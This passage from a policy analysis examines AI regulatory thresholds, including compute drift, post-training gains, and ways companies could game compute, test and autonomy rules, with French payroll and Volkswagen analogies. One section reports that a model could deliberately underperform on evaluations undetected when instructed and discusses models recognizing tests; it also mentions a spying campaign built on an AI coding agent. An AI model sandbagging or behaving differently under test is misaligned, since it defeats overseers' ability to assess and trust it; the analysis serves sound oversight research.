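Hyperdimensional described both problems in 2024. It argued that if lawmakers kept raising the threshold to match the frontier, the threshold would cover only the largest companies, while smaller ones would soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If lawmakers left the threshold alone, it would eventually cover much of the industry. Hyperdimensional concluded that compute shouldn't trigger regulation of models at all, although governments could still require reports at the frontier. That conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. A smaller company that reaches a capability two years late may be dangerous, but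 regulators and defenders have had two years to study it in other companies' models.

### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known early case against compute thresholds. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) presents her argument for policymakers. It separates two claims that drafters tend to treat as one: that more training compute means more capability, and that more capability means more risk.

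Cohere disputes the first claim by pointing to better data, new model designs and improvements made after the main stage of training. It also lists small models that beat much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion, and Llama 3, with 8 billion, outperformed Falcon, with 180 billion. In some studies, more compute worsened performance on particular tasks.

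These examples are less damaging than they look, because parameter count isn't the same as training compute. By the 6*ND* formula, a model with 8 billion parameters uses as much compute as one with 176 billion if it trains on 22 times as many tokens. In another example, Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a system that recognized cats, and a year later researchers did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors. That result would have undermined a rule that counted processors, but it is weaker evidence against a rule that counts operations, because graphics processors mostly do the same arithmetic faster.

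Ho and colleagues found that, among models built with the same methods, ten times more compute raised ability by about 0.39 units on their scale, or roughly 70 percent of a year's progress at the frontier. This suggests that compute is still a useful guide when regulators compare models built with similar methods at about the same time. But the relationship between compute and ability changes over time, as Hooker predicted, and a compute threshold in a statute can stay in force for years.

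Cohere's second point is about harm errors. Doctors use a threshold for low birth weight, and aviation regulators use one for the risk of hitting obstacles near airports. Good evidence connects both measurements to the harm, but the harm from an AI model also depends on its training data, its safeguards and where people use it. Cohere sells models to businesses and had an interest in avoiding burdensome rules, but these are real gaps in the case for compute thresholds.

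Other indexes can also stop tracking capability as expected. OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen much faster since the start of 2026, but Radar Digital reports that capability scores haven't accelerated as much and that researchers don't yet agree on why. A limit on loss based on the older relationship would have stopped developers at a lower level of capability than its drafters expected, the opposite of what happened with compute.

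Capability tests don't rely on such a conversion, so they avoid that source of error. But they have to keep working, and this is becoming harder for the abilities that Kinniment and colleagues measure.

### Gains made after training

A model can also become more capable after its developer has finished training and testing it. Goemans and colleagues describe three sources of such gains.

The first is inference. A model in use can reason for longer, or produce many answers and select the best. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers immediately might require only 10²⁴ in a model that does more work per answer. These figures are illustrative, but such a model would be below both the American and the European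 thresholds.

Another source is the software around a model, often called scaffolding, which gives it tools and divides work among several copies. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and was the first AI agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software flaw. In the fall of 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code for a spying campaign. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but once someone has developed a good scaffold, others can copy it at almost no cost.

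The third is restricted assets, such as classified data on pathogens or undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialized data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, that equals almost four years of algorithmic progress. Few people have such assets, but a developer without them can't test what its model would do with them.

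The formula for drift can include any of these gains. If an improvement after training is worth *s* times as much training compute, the requirement falls to *C* / (*s* × *g*ᵗ). Suppose a capability originally takes 10²⁷ operations and the legal threshold is 10²⁶. With *g* at 6, developers can train models with the capability below the threshold after 15 months. A scaffold worth a fivefold increase in compute shortens that to less than five months.

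Critics object that the underlying model still limits what scaffolding and inference can achieve. Many of the most impressive demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, so critics argue that a rule covering frontier models would still address the main source of danger. Goemans and colleagues accept much of this and want to supplement rules about models, not replace them. But they reply that as freely available models improve, more people can use them to reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the best performance still requires a frontier model.

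Suppose a system becomes dangerous at 100 points on some scale, and good scaffolding adds 15. A frontier model at 90 is dangerous with scaffolding, and a free model at 70 isn't. At first, a rule that covers only the frontier model misses nothing. If free models gain 15 points a year, they become dangerous with scaffolding after one year and without it after two. The critics are right about the first year, but after that the rule misses dangerous models that anyone can download.

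Testing also has to change when forecasts are wrong. Goemans and colleagues note that developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get a model to do within a given time, because the model's absolute limit is too hard to find. This is more practical, but it requires another forecast, of what attackers will be able to afford. A developer might assume that an attacker has $10,000 to spend on computation, but if prices fall, someone with $1,000 could afford the same attack.

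Some changes affect harm without changing what any single model can do. If thousands of banks use the same model, one subtle flaw can cause them all to make the same mistake, but a capability test would give the same result as when only one bank used it. Relying on capability tests can also lead regulators to overestimate harm. The US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screen orders. If screening became universal and worked well, a model's advice on pathogens would be less dangerous than it is today.

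### How far off forecasts have been

Recent forecasts of AI progress have more often been too slow than too fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the previous two years. Growth in METR's measure, which is based on the length of tasks that AI can complete, sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering.

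Ho and colleagues found a similar change on their own scale, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. Someone who extended the old trend in April 2024 would have expected 0.704 units of progress by April 2026. At the new rate, that much progress took only about a year. A law timed to take effect just before a particular capability arrived could therefore have come into force about a year too late.

In a separate exercise covering a shorter period, Ho and colleagues extended the trend as it stood in September 2024, which they chose as the worst possible moment for a forecaster because it came just before the first reasoning models. The resulting forecast was only slightly too low over the following year. Their method for detecting accelerations is unreliable, since it reported one 38 percent of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none. Still, Epoch AI and METR found changes in the same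 direction.

Longer-range forecasts are much less precise. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues projected that by October 2028 AI would be able to do tasks that take a person 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Even if the trend continued, lawmakers planning for 2028 would have to allow for that whole range.

Outsiders have also overestimated how much compute developers use. According to IT之家, McCandlish said this was generally true of Claude. Nesov, for instance, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and has now lowered his estimate. Models became capable sooner and used less compute than people expected, and both make it more likely that a dangerous model will fall below a compute threshold.

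Hyperdimensional's forecast that smaller developers would catch up using less compute has held up well. It also forecast that a fixed threshold would cover a much broader range of the industry within a few years. That has not happened at 10²⁶, since even one of the leading developers trains most of its models below that level.

### When it pays to cover everyone

These errors matter most when they change which rule is better. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, and a compute threshold applies a safety duty to the 20 largest. Extending the duty to the other 980 at $0.1 million each would cost $98 million a year. Suppose also that a missed case would cause $10 billion of harm. The extension pays for itself if the yearly chance of a missed case that the duty would prevent is above

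$98 million / $10 billion = 0.98 percent.

If the duty would stop only half of the disasters, the yearly chance of a disaster among the 980 models would have to be about 2 percent for the duty to break even. Replacing the duty with a $1,000 checklist would cut the cost to $0.98 million. But if the checklist stopped only one disaster in a hundred, the break-even chance would again be 0.98 percent. Switching to a less expensive duty lowers the break-even chance only if effectiveness falls by a smaller proportion than cost.

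Drift can move a rule across this line. Suppose the dangerous capability takes 10²⁷ operations at first, the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and efficiency improves sixfold each year. Assume each uncovered model with the capability has an independent 0.2 percent chance each year of causing a disaster that the duty would have prevented. The numbers of uncovered models below are invented, but they grow as the capability takes less compute.

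| Year | Operations needed | Uncovered models with the capability | Yearly chance of a preventable disaster | Expected harm avoided by the extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 4 | 0.8% | $80 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 40 | 7.7% | $770 million |

For the first two years, the threshold is the better rule, and extending the duty to everyone would waste $98 million a year. In year 2, the extension still costs slightly more than it saves, but one more uncovered model would raise the chance to almost exactly 1 percent and make the extension worthwhile. By year 3, it saves nearly eight times its cost, even though the law hasn't changed and no model is more dangerous than those the drafters had in mind.

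The date of the change depends heavily on *g*. If efficiency improved only 1.7-fold a year, the capability would still take more compute than the threshold after four years, and a legislature that had covered everyone from the start would have spent more than $390 million unnecessarily. If efficiency improved fiftyfold a year, the capability would take only 2 × 10²⁵ operations after one year. Both rates are within the range that Ho and colleagues considered possible. A scaffold equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute would bring the change forward by about 11 months at the sixfold rate.

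An error in the estimate of harm could reverse the result. If a disaster would cost $1 billion instead of $10 billion, the extension would be worth its cost only if the yearly chance of a disaster exceeded 9.8 percent, which it wouldn't even in year 3. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, the extension would already be worth its cost in year 2, when the expected harm avoided would be eight times the cost of the duty.

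## How each kind of rule is gamed

A company games a rule when it changes the index reading, or its legal classification, without reducing the risk the rule addresses. Better algorithms can take a model below a compute threshold whether or not its developer intends that result. Gaming can be lawful. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses "avoision" for conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose.

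### When avoidance pays

A developer has a financial reason to avoid a rule when avoidance costs less than compliance. Suppose crossing 10²⁶ operations brings duties that cost $5 million, and each 10²⁴ operations a developer cuts from its training run costs it $400,000 in revenue because the model is slightly worse. A developer that planned to use 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations would save $5 million and lose $2 million by stopping at the threshold, but one that planned to use 1.3 × 10²⁶ would lose $12 million, so it complies. The two costs are equal at 1.125 × 10²⁶. Models planned between 10²⁶ and 1.125 × 10²⁶ operations therefore end up just below the threshold, a pattern economists call bunching.

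A slightly smaller training run can produce a model that is only a little weaker and hardly any safer. By the estimates of Ho and colleagues, a developer that cut a run from 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 0.99 × 10²⁶ operations would give up about 12 days of progress at the frontier.

A developer could also leave the run as it is and illegally report a smaller number. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught.

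### French payrolls and Volkswagen diesels

In France, a firm with 50 or more workers must set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other things. Tax returns show a cluster of firms with 49 employees and a sharp drop at 50. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates that these duties are equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labor. In its model, crossing the threshold is worthwhile only for a firm that would grow to about 59 workers, where the duties cost about €13,900 a year. About 12 percent of firms with 49 employees stayed at exactly that size for two years in a row, compared with 4 percent of firms with 47. The paper estimates the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely.

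Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, found that many firms had hired workers without declaring them, although those figures suggest that firms stopped hiring. The cluster disappeared when they rebuilt each firm's headcount from payroll records, using the same definition as the tax form. At the threshold, the share of firms that under-reported their headcount jumped from about 50 to 70 percent. Firms with 50 workers were especially likely to leave out one, and firms with 51 to leave out two.

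Firms faced no tax penalty for a wrong headcount on the tax form, but a false payroll declaration could bring heavy fines. Unions and employees could often see only the tax figure. The share of firms that had a works council, or were trying to elect one, rose from about 25 to 60 percent once the declared size passed 49. Garicano and colleagues had obtained similar cost estimates from payroll data, because their method relies mainly on the drop in the number of firms at all sizes above 50. Their estimate of the economic cost may therefore still hold, but the cluster of firms just below 50 employees looks mostly like misreporting.

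According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen equipped about 590,000 American diesel vehicles with software that detected emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. In normal driving, some of these vehicles emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The Congressional Research Service (2016) cites a reported total of 11 million affected vehicles worldwide.

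Official laboratory tests could not reveal this. The ICCT's report *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes how the ICCT, a research organization that studies vehicle emissions, hired West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment. One car covered nearly 4,000 kilometers. The two Volkswagens exceeded the standard by factors of 15 to 35 and 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

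Both cases illustrate Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Laboratory emissions are a good guide to road emissions if a car works the same way in both places. Once permission to sell cars depended on the laboratory result, Volkswagen had a reason to improve that result alone. An AI index has the same weakness if a developer can change a model's score without changing how dangerous it is. For example, a developer could raise a model's perplexity by training it to assign some probability to a nonsense token.

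### Four gaps in compute thresholds

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways to make a model more capable without a matching rise in the compute that counts toward a threshold. The paper doesn't identify any developer that has used one to avoid a law. It was written while President Biden's executive order was in force, and later laws have closed some of the gaps.

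| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed fix | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fine-tuning of a model below the threshold | None, but the extra training might not count | Count fine-tuning above 15 percent of the original compute | The EU and New York count it |
| Using an existing model to teach a new one | Up to about tenfold | Cover the new model if its teacher was above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold | New York has dropped its clause on distilled models |
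| Adding untrained parameters to a trained model | 20 to 76 percent | Lower the American threshold to 5 × 10²⁵ or even 2 × 10²⁵ | The EU and New York probably count both stages, but don't adjust for the saving |
| Using more computation per answer | About 100-fold, for 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation | Add the equivalent amount of training compute | No regime counts it |

The 15 percent figure for fine-tuning comes from a scaling law. Pistillo and Villalobos took a 2 percent fall in a model's loss as the smallest improvement that clearly exceeded random variation. In the data they used, that takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original compute, or about 14.4 percent more. Their exemption for smaller amounts would spare the many people who adapt other companies' models with little compute, but it would create a new threshold to stay below. A developer that used 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations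 for pre-training and 10²⁵ for fine-tuning would be above New York's threshold. Under their rule, the fine-tuning wouldn't count because it used only 10.5 percent as much compute as the pre-training.

The EU already has a threshold like this for companies that modify someone else's model, set at a third of the original model's training compute. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a legal commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, describes institutions that quickly changed what a model could do by fine-tuning it with far less compute than that. Those institutions may not have considered the threshold, but a company that wanted to avoid it could make similar changes and stay well below it.

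A developer could also train a teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and use it to train a smaller student model below the threshold, which it would sell. In New York, the company would still be a frontier developer because it had trained the teacher, but it wouldn't have to report on the student. In the EU, the computation used to generate the student's training text would count toward the student's total, but Pistillo and Villalobos found nothing in the Act that covers the teacher's training.

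The tenfold saving is probably an overestimate. Some of the evidence for it measures the student's size rather than the compute used to train it. In one direct comparison, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, which is a 2.5-fold saving. A rule covering every student of a large teacher would also apply to some very small projects. A team of six built Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, using outputs from GPT-4 and ChatGPT. If GPT-4 was above the threshold, Orca's developers would have had the full set of duties under such a rule.

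Adding parameters works because the trained part gives the larger model a head start. In one experiment, models grown this way needed about half the compute to match ordinary ones. At that rate, a developer could use 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that would normally take 1.8 × 10²⁶, without any false reporting.

Developers can reduce training compute the most by using more computation per answer, and the rules still allow this. *Beyond Training* found that every regime it examined bases its duties on training compute and none on inference. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations might perform like one trained with 10²⁶ if it used up to a thousand times the usual computation per answer. They note that this may be uneconomical because the developer pays for the extra computation on every request. That would be expensive for a company with millions of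 users, but perhaps not for a group that needed the model for a few difficult attacks. The fix Pistillo and Villalobos propose is also hard to apply, since a user can change the amount of computation per answer from one day to the next.

Spreading a training run over several data centers doesn't change the total computation. A developer that splits 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations evenly among three data centers is still above the American threshold. But a rule that required each data center to identify customers who exceed that threshold wouldn't apply to any of the three. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* raises this possibility, but considers leading AI companies unlikely to hide their runs this way. The data centers would also have to synchronize billions of changing numbers over long distances, which makes this harder than most ways to avoid a rule.

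Outsiders can't easily look for bunching in AI, because developers rarely publish their training compute. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ operations isn't evidence of gaming, since the company has recommended a lower threshold.

### Tests that companies run on themselves

Under the company frameworks, the developer that would have to pay for safeguards usually designs the test, runs it and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. The developer can lower the model's score by giving it fewer attempts or worse tools. This also costs less than testing properly, in addition to anything the developer saves by avoiding safeguards.

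Anthropic's 2024 review of its own compliance found that some evaluations had left out standard techniques. Nothing in the company's account suggests that it did this to get lower scores. But a company that left them out for that purpose could have gotten the same scores, and outsiders would have had trouble telling the difference.

A company could also repeat a test and report only the result it likes. Suppose a model is exactly at the threshold, so each round of testing has an even chance of putting it below. If the company runs four independent rounds and reports only the lowest score, the model will appear below the threshold about 94 percent of the time, even though the reported score is genuine. Requiring companies to register tests in advance and report all of them would prevent this, provided someone could check for unregistered rounds.

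Companies that write their own requirements can change them. Anthropic did this shortly before a security requirement first applied, and OpenAI has reserved the right to do so, but neither fact shows that the company was trying to avoid a duty. When a threshold is vague, a company may not need to change it formally, because the company itself decides what counts as "significant" help with a weapon.

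The closest parallel to Volkswagen is a model that recognizes a test and behaves differently. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do this, but a model might learn it during training without anyone intending it, in which case an honest company could unknowingly file a false result. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when evaluators told it to, could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra does so unprompted, or that any developer has trained a model to do it.

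### A person who only approves

A rule based on autonomy depends on what a person does, so a company can try to change a system's classification by adding a person, which Yew and colleagues call a human "veneer". The EU AI Act defines an AI system partly as having some degree of autonomy, and a company might argue that a program has none if it only gives advice that an employee is free to ignore. Yew and colleagues cite an estimate that bringing an AI system into compliance with the Act can cost as much as €400,000. If an employee paid €60,000 a year to click "approve" could take the system outside the Act, the company would save up to €340,000 in the first year.

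The argument that having a human overseer puts a system outside the law looks weak under the EU Act, because the Act itself requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Avoiding the rules this way is still a practical concern, since people tend to rely too much on advice from AI. Yew and colleagues give a comparable example from American medicine, where scholars have argued that a company can sometimes avoid the rules on medical devices by having a professional review the software's output.

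Companies can also lobby for a favorable category before a law passes. Yew and colleagues report that Workday, which sells recruitment software, has proposed policies that would cover AI only if it was a "controlling" factor in an important decision. An employer could then say that the software only ranked the applicants and a manager made the decision. A company that lobbies for a narrower rule may sincerely think it is better.

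In weapons policy, the equivalent is an operator who approves targets without judging them. If software proposes 300 targets an hour and one operator approves them all, each gets 12 seconds. The weapon could still count as semi-autonomous, so no senior official would have to review it. An armed service could also describe an autonomous mode as unintended, or claim urgency to get a waiver when the real problem was a slow review. The wording of the Pentagon's directive leaves room for all three, but there appears to be no public record of a service doing any of them to avoid the review. Little is published about the reviews, so the lack of a record is only weak reassurance.

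### Duties that ignore capability

A company can game a capability-agnostic rule by changing who owes the duty or whether the duty applies, but not by lowering a compute figure or a test score. Liability is the clearest case. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets sells a product with a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a $10 billion accident. It can expect to pay an average of $100 million a year in damages. If a subsidiary with only $200 million in assets sells the product instead, and courts don't hold the parent responsible, that average falls to $2 million. The parent could keep the valuable model and license it to the subsidiary, so that the subsidiary never owns much that victims could claim.

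The judgment-proof problem implies that an AI developer could limit its liability by putting risky work in a subsidiary with few assets, but there appears to be no documented case of a developer doing this. Courts sometimes hold a parent company liable for a shell subsidiary, though victims would probably have to fight a long case first.

Companies can also exploit exemptions. The EU AI Act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, so a company could label commercial work as research until it was ready to sell the result. Yew and colleagues compare this with Japan's use of a research exemption in international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. They also describe "reverse AI washing", in which a company puts ordinary software around an AI system and claims that the whole product isn't AI. For example, a company could use an AI model to label a collection of videos in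 advance, then use a simple keyword search to find videos by their labels.

A company could also present a product for schools as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in education. The EU treats many educational uses as high-risk, and Yew and colleagues consider the duties for those uses heavier than the duties for general-purpose models. When they wrote in June 2025, the Act was so new that little gaming of it had been documented. Most of their examples are therefore predictions backed by cases from other fields.

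The argument that a law doesn't apply because the conduct took place elsewhere can fail. Google made this argument about an Illinois law on biometric data, such as measurements of faces, saying that the relevant conduct had taken place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that people in Illinois had uploaded the photographs.

Vague duties are easy to meet on paper alone. A company that has to "manage risks" can write a long document that changes nothing about its product, and an inspector who checks only for a document will be satisfied. A test designed to be passed has the same effect, but it produces a score that someone can question.

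A company can also dispute that its system caused the harm. Yew and colleagues cite the legal scholar Sandra Wachter's suggestion that firms might add a token "human in the loop" so that they can blame that person and avoid liability. Suppose a company would expect to pay $50 million a year in damages if victims could always prove causation. Lowering their chance of proving it from 80 to 40 percent, perhaps by keeping few records, would save the company $20 million a year. Lawmakers could remove that advantage by requiring companies to keep records and letting courts presume causation when the records are missing.

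### Making avoidance harder

An anti-avoidance clause lets a regulator disregard the form of an arrangement. Some clauses depend on the company's purpose, which is hard to prove in AI. For example, a developer that distills a large model into a small one can truthfully say that the small one is cheaper to run, whether or not it also wanted to avoid a rule.

A rule can prevent developers from gaming a compute threshold by also depending on what the trained model can do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) take this approach to deciding which models are general-purpose. They use a guideline figure of 10²³ operations for models that generate language, or images or video from text, but a model below that figure still counts if, exceptionally, it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations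 doesn't count if it can only transcribe speech. Cutting a training run from 1.05 × 10²³ to 0.99 × 10²³ operations would therefore gain a developer little if the model remained just as general.

The EU's threshold for systemic risk is harder to game than the American ones because the Commission can also designate models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. But a start-up that stays below that figure without trying to game the rule can't be sure that it is exempt.

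Regulators can also count related training runs together. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and its sister company fine-tunes it with 2 × 10²⁵, the total exceeds 10²⁶, though neither company has used that much. A law that treated companies under common ownership as one developer would apply the threshold to their combined total. For runs spread over several data centers, Ansari describes a proposal in which each provider tracks a customer's processor-hours and issues a warning at set fractions of the threshold. With a warning at a quarter of 10²⁶, each of the three providers in the split run would report 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Someone would still have to recognize that the reports concerned the same customer and add them up.

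Independent testers caught Volkswagen because they measured the cars in use and didn't need the company's permission. Outsiders can do something similar with a released AI model by comparing its behavior in tests with its behavior in ordinary work. They can't do this with a model that a company uses only internally, unless the law gives them access. Independence also helps less if the model can detect tests, since it may detect an outsider's test too. Testers would then need to vary their methods as well as make that comparison. Test-detecting software had been in some Volkswagen cars for about six years when the EPA announced, a week after accusing the company, that it would start screening for such software.

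To check a system's autonomy level, investigators could examine records of how long operators take to review targets and how often they reject them. But a high approval rate may only mean that the software is good, so planting mistakes in an exercise would be more informative. If operators approve 95 of 100 obviously wrong targets, they aren't exercising much judgment, even if the manual requires it.

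Audits work best when they compare two figures that a company reports for different reasons. French payroll records exposed false headcounts because social security contributions depended on those records. Cloud billing records could expose false compute figures in the same way. The EU's AI Office could also check whether models bunch just below its threshold of 10²⁵ operations, since it can request the training compute of models below the threshold. If it found 12 models just below and two just above, it would have good reason to examine the 12.

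To deter violations, penalties have to be large compared with the cost of compliance. If compliance costs $5 million, New York's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation wouldn't by itself deter even a developer that was certain to be caught, although bad publicity and higher fines for later violations might. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the EU's maximum as 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. A company with a turnover of €5 billion could therefore be fined €150 million, and a violation that saved it €5 million would lose money on average if the chance of paying the full fine was above 3.3 percent.

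The prospect of large penalties didn't stop Volkswagen from selling the affected vehicles for years. It eventually agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil claims, or about $7,300 for each one in the United States, on top of earlier settlements.

Lawmakers can also reduce the incentive by making duties rise gradually. In the earlier example, crossing 10²⁶ operations brought $5 million in costs at once. Suppose the cost instead rose by $250,000 for each additional 10²⁴ operations until it reached $5 million. Cutting 10²⁴ operations would then save at most $250,000 and lose $400,000 in revenue, so it wouldn't be worthwhile. In practice, the last part of a training run may be worth little more than it costs, so some developers would still trim their runs slightly, but the runs wouldn't cluster at one size.

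Real duties are harder to divide than dollar amounts because a company can't conduct a tenth of an audit. But a law could require only a notification at the lowest level and add testing and audits at higher levels. Companies would have less reason to avoid each step because it would add less. The EU has done something similar for companies that modify models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that crosses the one-third threshold has to document only its changes and new training data, not the entire model. Gradual duties don't reduce the incentive to misreport for a company far above the threshold, which would still save the full $5 million.

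The table gives rough judgments of how these forms of gaming compare.

| Form of gaming | Cost to the company | Visibility to outsiders | Ease of correction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training just below a compute threshold | Low for runs near the threshold | Low unless developers disclose compute | Fairly easy, with gradual duties | Predicted from incentives |
| Reusing or expanding models, or using more computation per answer | Low to high | Low, since all have ordinary uses | Hard, because the savings are uncertain | Techniques documented, avoidance only argued |
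| Misreporting compute | Very low if nobody checks | Low without billing records | Moderate, with audits and large fines | Similar misreporting documented in French firms |
| Weak or selective testing | Less than proper testing | Low | Moderate, if independent testers have access | Weak testing documented, intent not shown |
| A model that recognizes tests | Possibly nothing | Very low | Hard | Documented in cars; in AI, only deliberate failure on instruction |
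| An operator who only approves | Low | Low without operating records | Moderate, with planted mistakes | Overreliance documented, avoidance only argued |
| Favorable classification or waivers of weapons reviews | Low | Low, since decisions are rarely public | Fairly easy, with outside review | Only argued |
| A thinly funded subsidiary | Mostly legal fees | Fairly high, through company accounts | Fairly easy, with compulsory insurance or parent liability | Only argued for AI |
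| Paper compliance with vague duties | Low | Moderate, if documents are public | Moderate, with more specific duties | Only argued for the EU Act |
| Disputing causation | Moderate | High once a case reaches court | Moderate, with record-keeping duties | Only argued for AI |

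## How rules are updated and combined

Thresholds become less useful over time as algorithms improve and developers deliberately avoid them, so a law that depends on a threshold needs some way to change it. Lawmakers can let an agency adjust the number, order regular reviews, tie the threshold to the most advanced models, let officials select individual models, or make a rule expire. They can also combine a threshold with other tests and duties, so that less depends on getting one number right.

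### Letting an agency change the number

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations by a delegated act, which amends details of a law without reopening the rest. The AI Act requires it to do so when necessary to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, as advances such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware occur. The Commission must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect.

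That period begins only after the Commission has chosen a new threshold. If research, consultation and drafting took nine months, the whole change would take 12 to 15 months. Meanwhile, a company planning a large training run couldn't be sure which threshold would apply when the run finished. The Commission would also hear mostly from AI developers, since few other people have a reason to follow a technical debate about the threshold.

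The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would let a new under secretary of commerce raise its compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. The official would have to aim for a threshold that covers all models that present catastrophic risk and no others, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. But those advances are a reason to lower the threshold. If models trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations became dangerous, only Congress could lower the threshold to cover them.

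The restriction makes the law more predictable. A small developer would know that no agency could lower the threshold to cover it, and any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication. But the restriction also gives companies a reason to lobby the agency, while people who wanted a lower threshold would have to persuade Congress.

### Regular reviews

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and recommend whether to change them. The first report is due by January 1, 2027. The department must prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. Training compute meets the first two criteria better than test scores do, even if test scores are a better guide to danger.

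The department can only make recommendations, so the legislature has to pass any change. Suppose researchers find in March 2027 that the threshold is too high. The department includes this in its January 2028 report, and the legislature passes a bill that summer. New California laws usually start on January 1, so the change takes effect on January 1, 2029, 22 months after the discovery. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 27-fold in that time. A threshold that was right in March 2027 would therefore be about 27 times too high when it took effect.

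A two-thirds vote could put the bill into effect immediately, but that would still be about 18 months after the discovery. To keep up, the department would have to recommend a number based on where it expected algorithms to be in 2029, which reintroduces the forecast the review was supposed to replace. The review still has some value because the department has to explain its view in public every year, though it also gives companies a regular occasion to lobby.

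The July FRONTIER Act would require a review of its thresholds at least every two years, but in two years the compute needed to reach a given capability could have fallen 36-fold. The Pentagon reviews its autonomous weapons directive every year and has fewer changes to account for, because the directive's categories don't depend on how capable a weapon is.

The bill also has a provision for outdated tests. It would license independent organizations to assess the largest developers, and each organization would need a plan for keeping its methods up to date. If the government found that new technology had made those methods obsolete, it would have to revoke the organization's license. If models learned to recognize the current tests, this provision would probably be more useful than changing the threshold.

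### Thresholds that move with the frontier

With a relative threshold, nobody has to amend the law as models improve. Suppose a law covers any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. If the largest run used 10²⁷ operations, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ is covered. If another company then completes a run of 4 × 10²⁷, the threshold rises to 4 × 10²⁶ and the first model is no longer covered, although nothing about it has changed.

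If the threshold is a fraction of the compute used in the largest training run, the legislature sets the fraction once, and the threshold rises immediately when a company does a larger run. This leaves little to lobby about, but it makes planning harder because leading developers rarely publish their training compute. A regulator would have to collect the figures and announce the current threshold. The law could also fix each model's threshold on the day its training begins, so that developers know their duties in advance.

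By Kumar and Manning's forecast, a threshold that rises with the largest training runs would cover few enough models for a regulator to manage. But this approach makes drift worse. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year while algorithms become six times as efficient, a capability that takes exactly the threshold amount of compute today will take only 1/24 of next year's threshold.

A relative threshold is a good way to choose which models to study for new and unexpected abilities, since these will usually appear first in the most advanced models, but it is poorly suited to controlling a known danger. A model that can help an amateur make a pathogen doesn't become safer because someone else has trained a larger one, unless people have improved their defenses in the meantime.

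The EU defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, so its definition is a relative threshold based on capability rather than compute. Efficient algorithms don't cause the same problem here, because a model that matches the most advanced ones meets the definition however little compute it took to train. But a model can still stop meeting the definition when its competitors improve.

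Lawmakers could instead lower a compute threshold by a formula, for example by dividing it by six every year, so that companies could predict it years ahead. A threshold of 10²⁶ would fall to 4.6 × 10²³ after three years. If efficiency had improved fourfold a year over that time, the threshold would be about 3.4 times too low, and if it had improved twentyfold a year, the threshold would be about 37 times too high.

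### Designation and expiry dates

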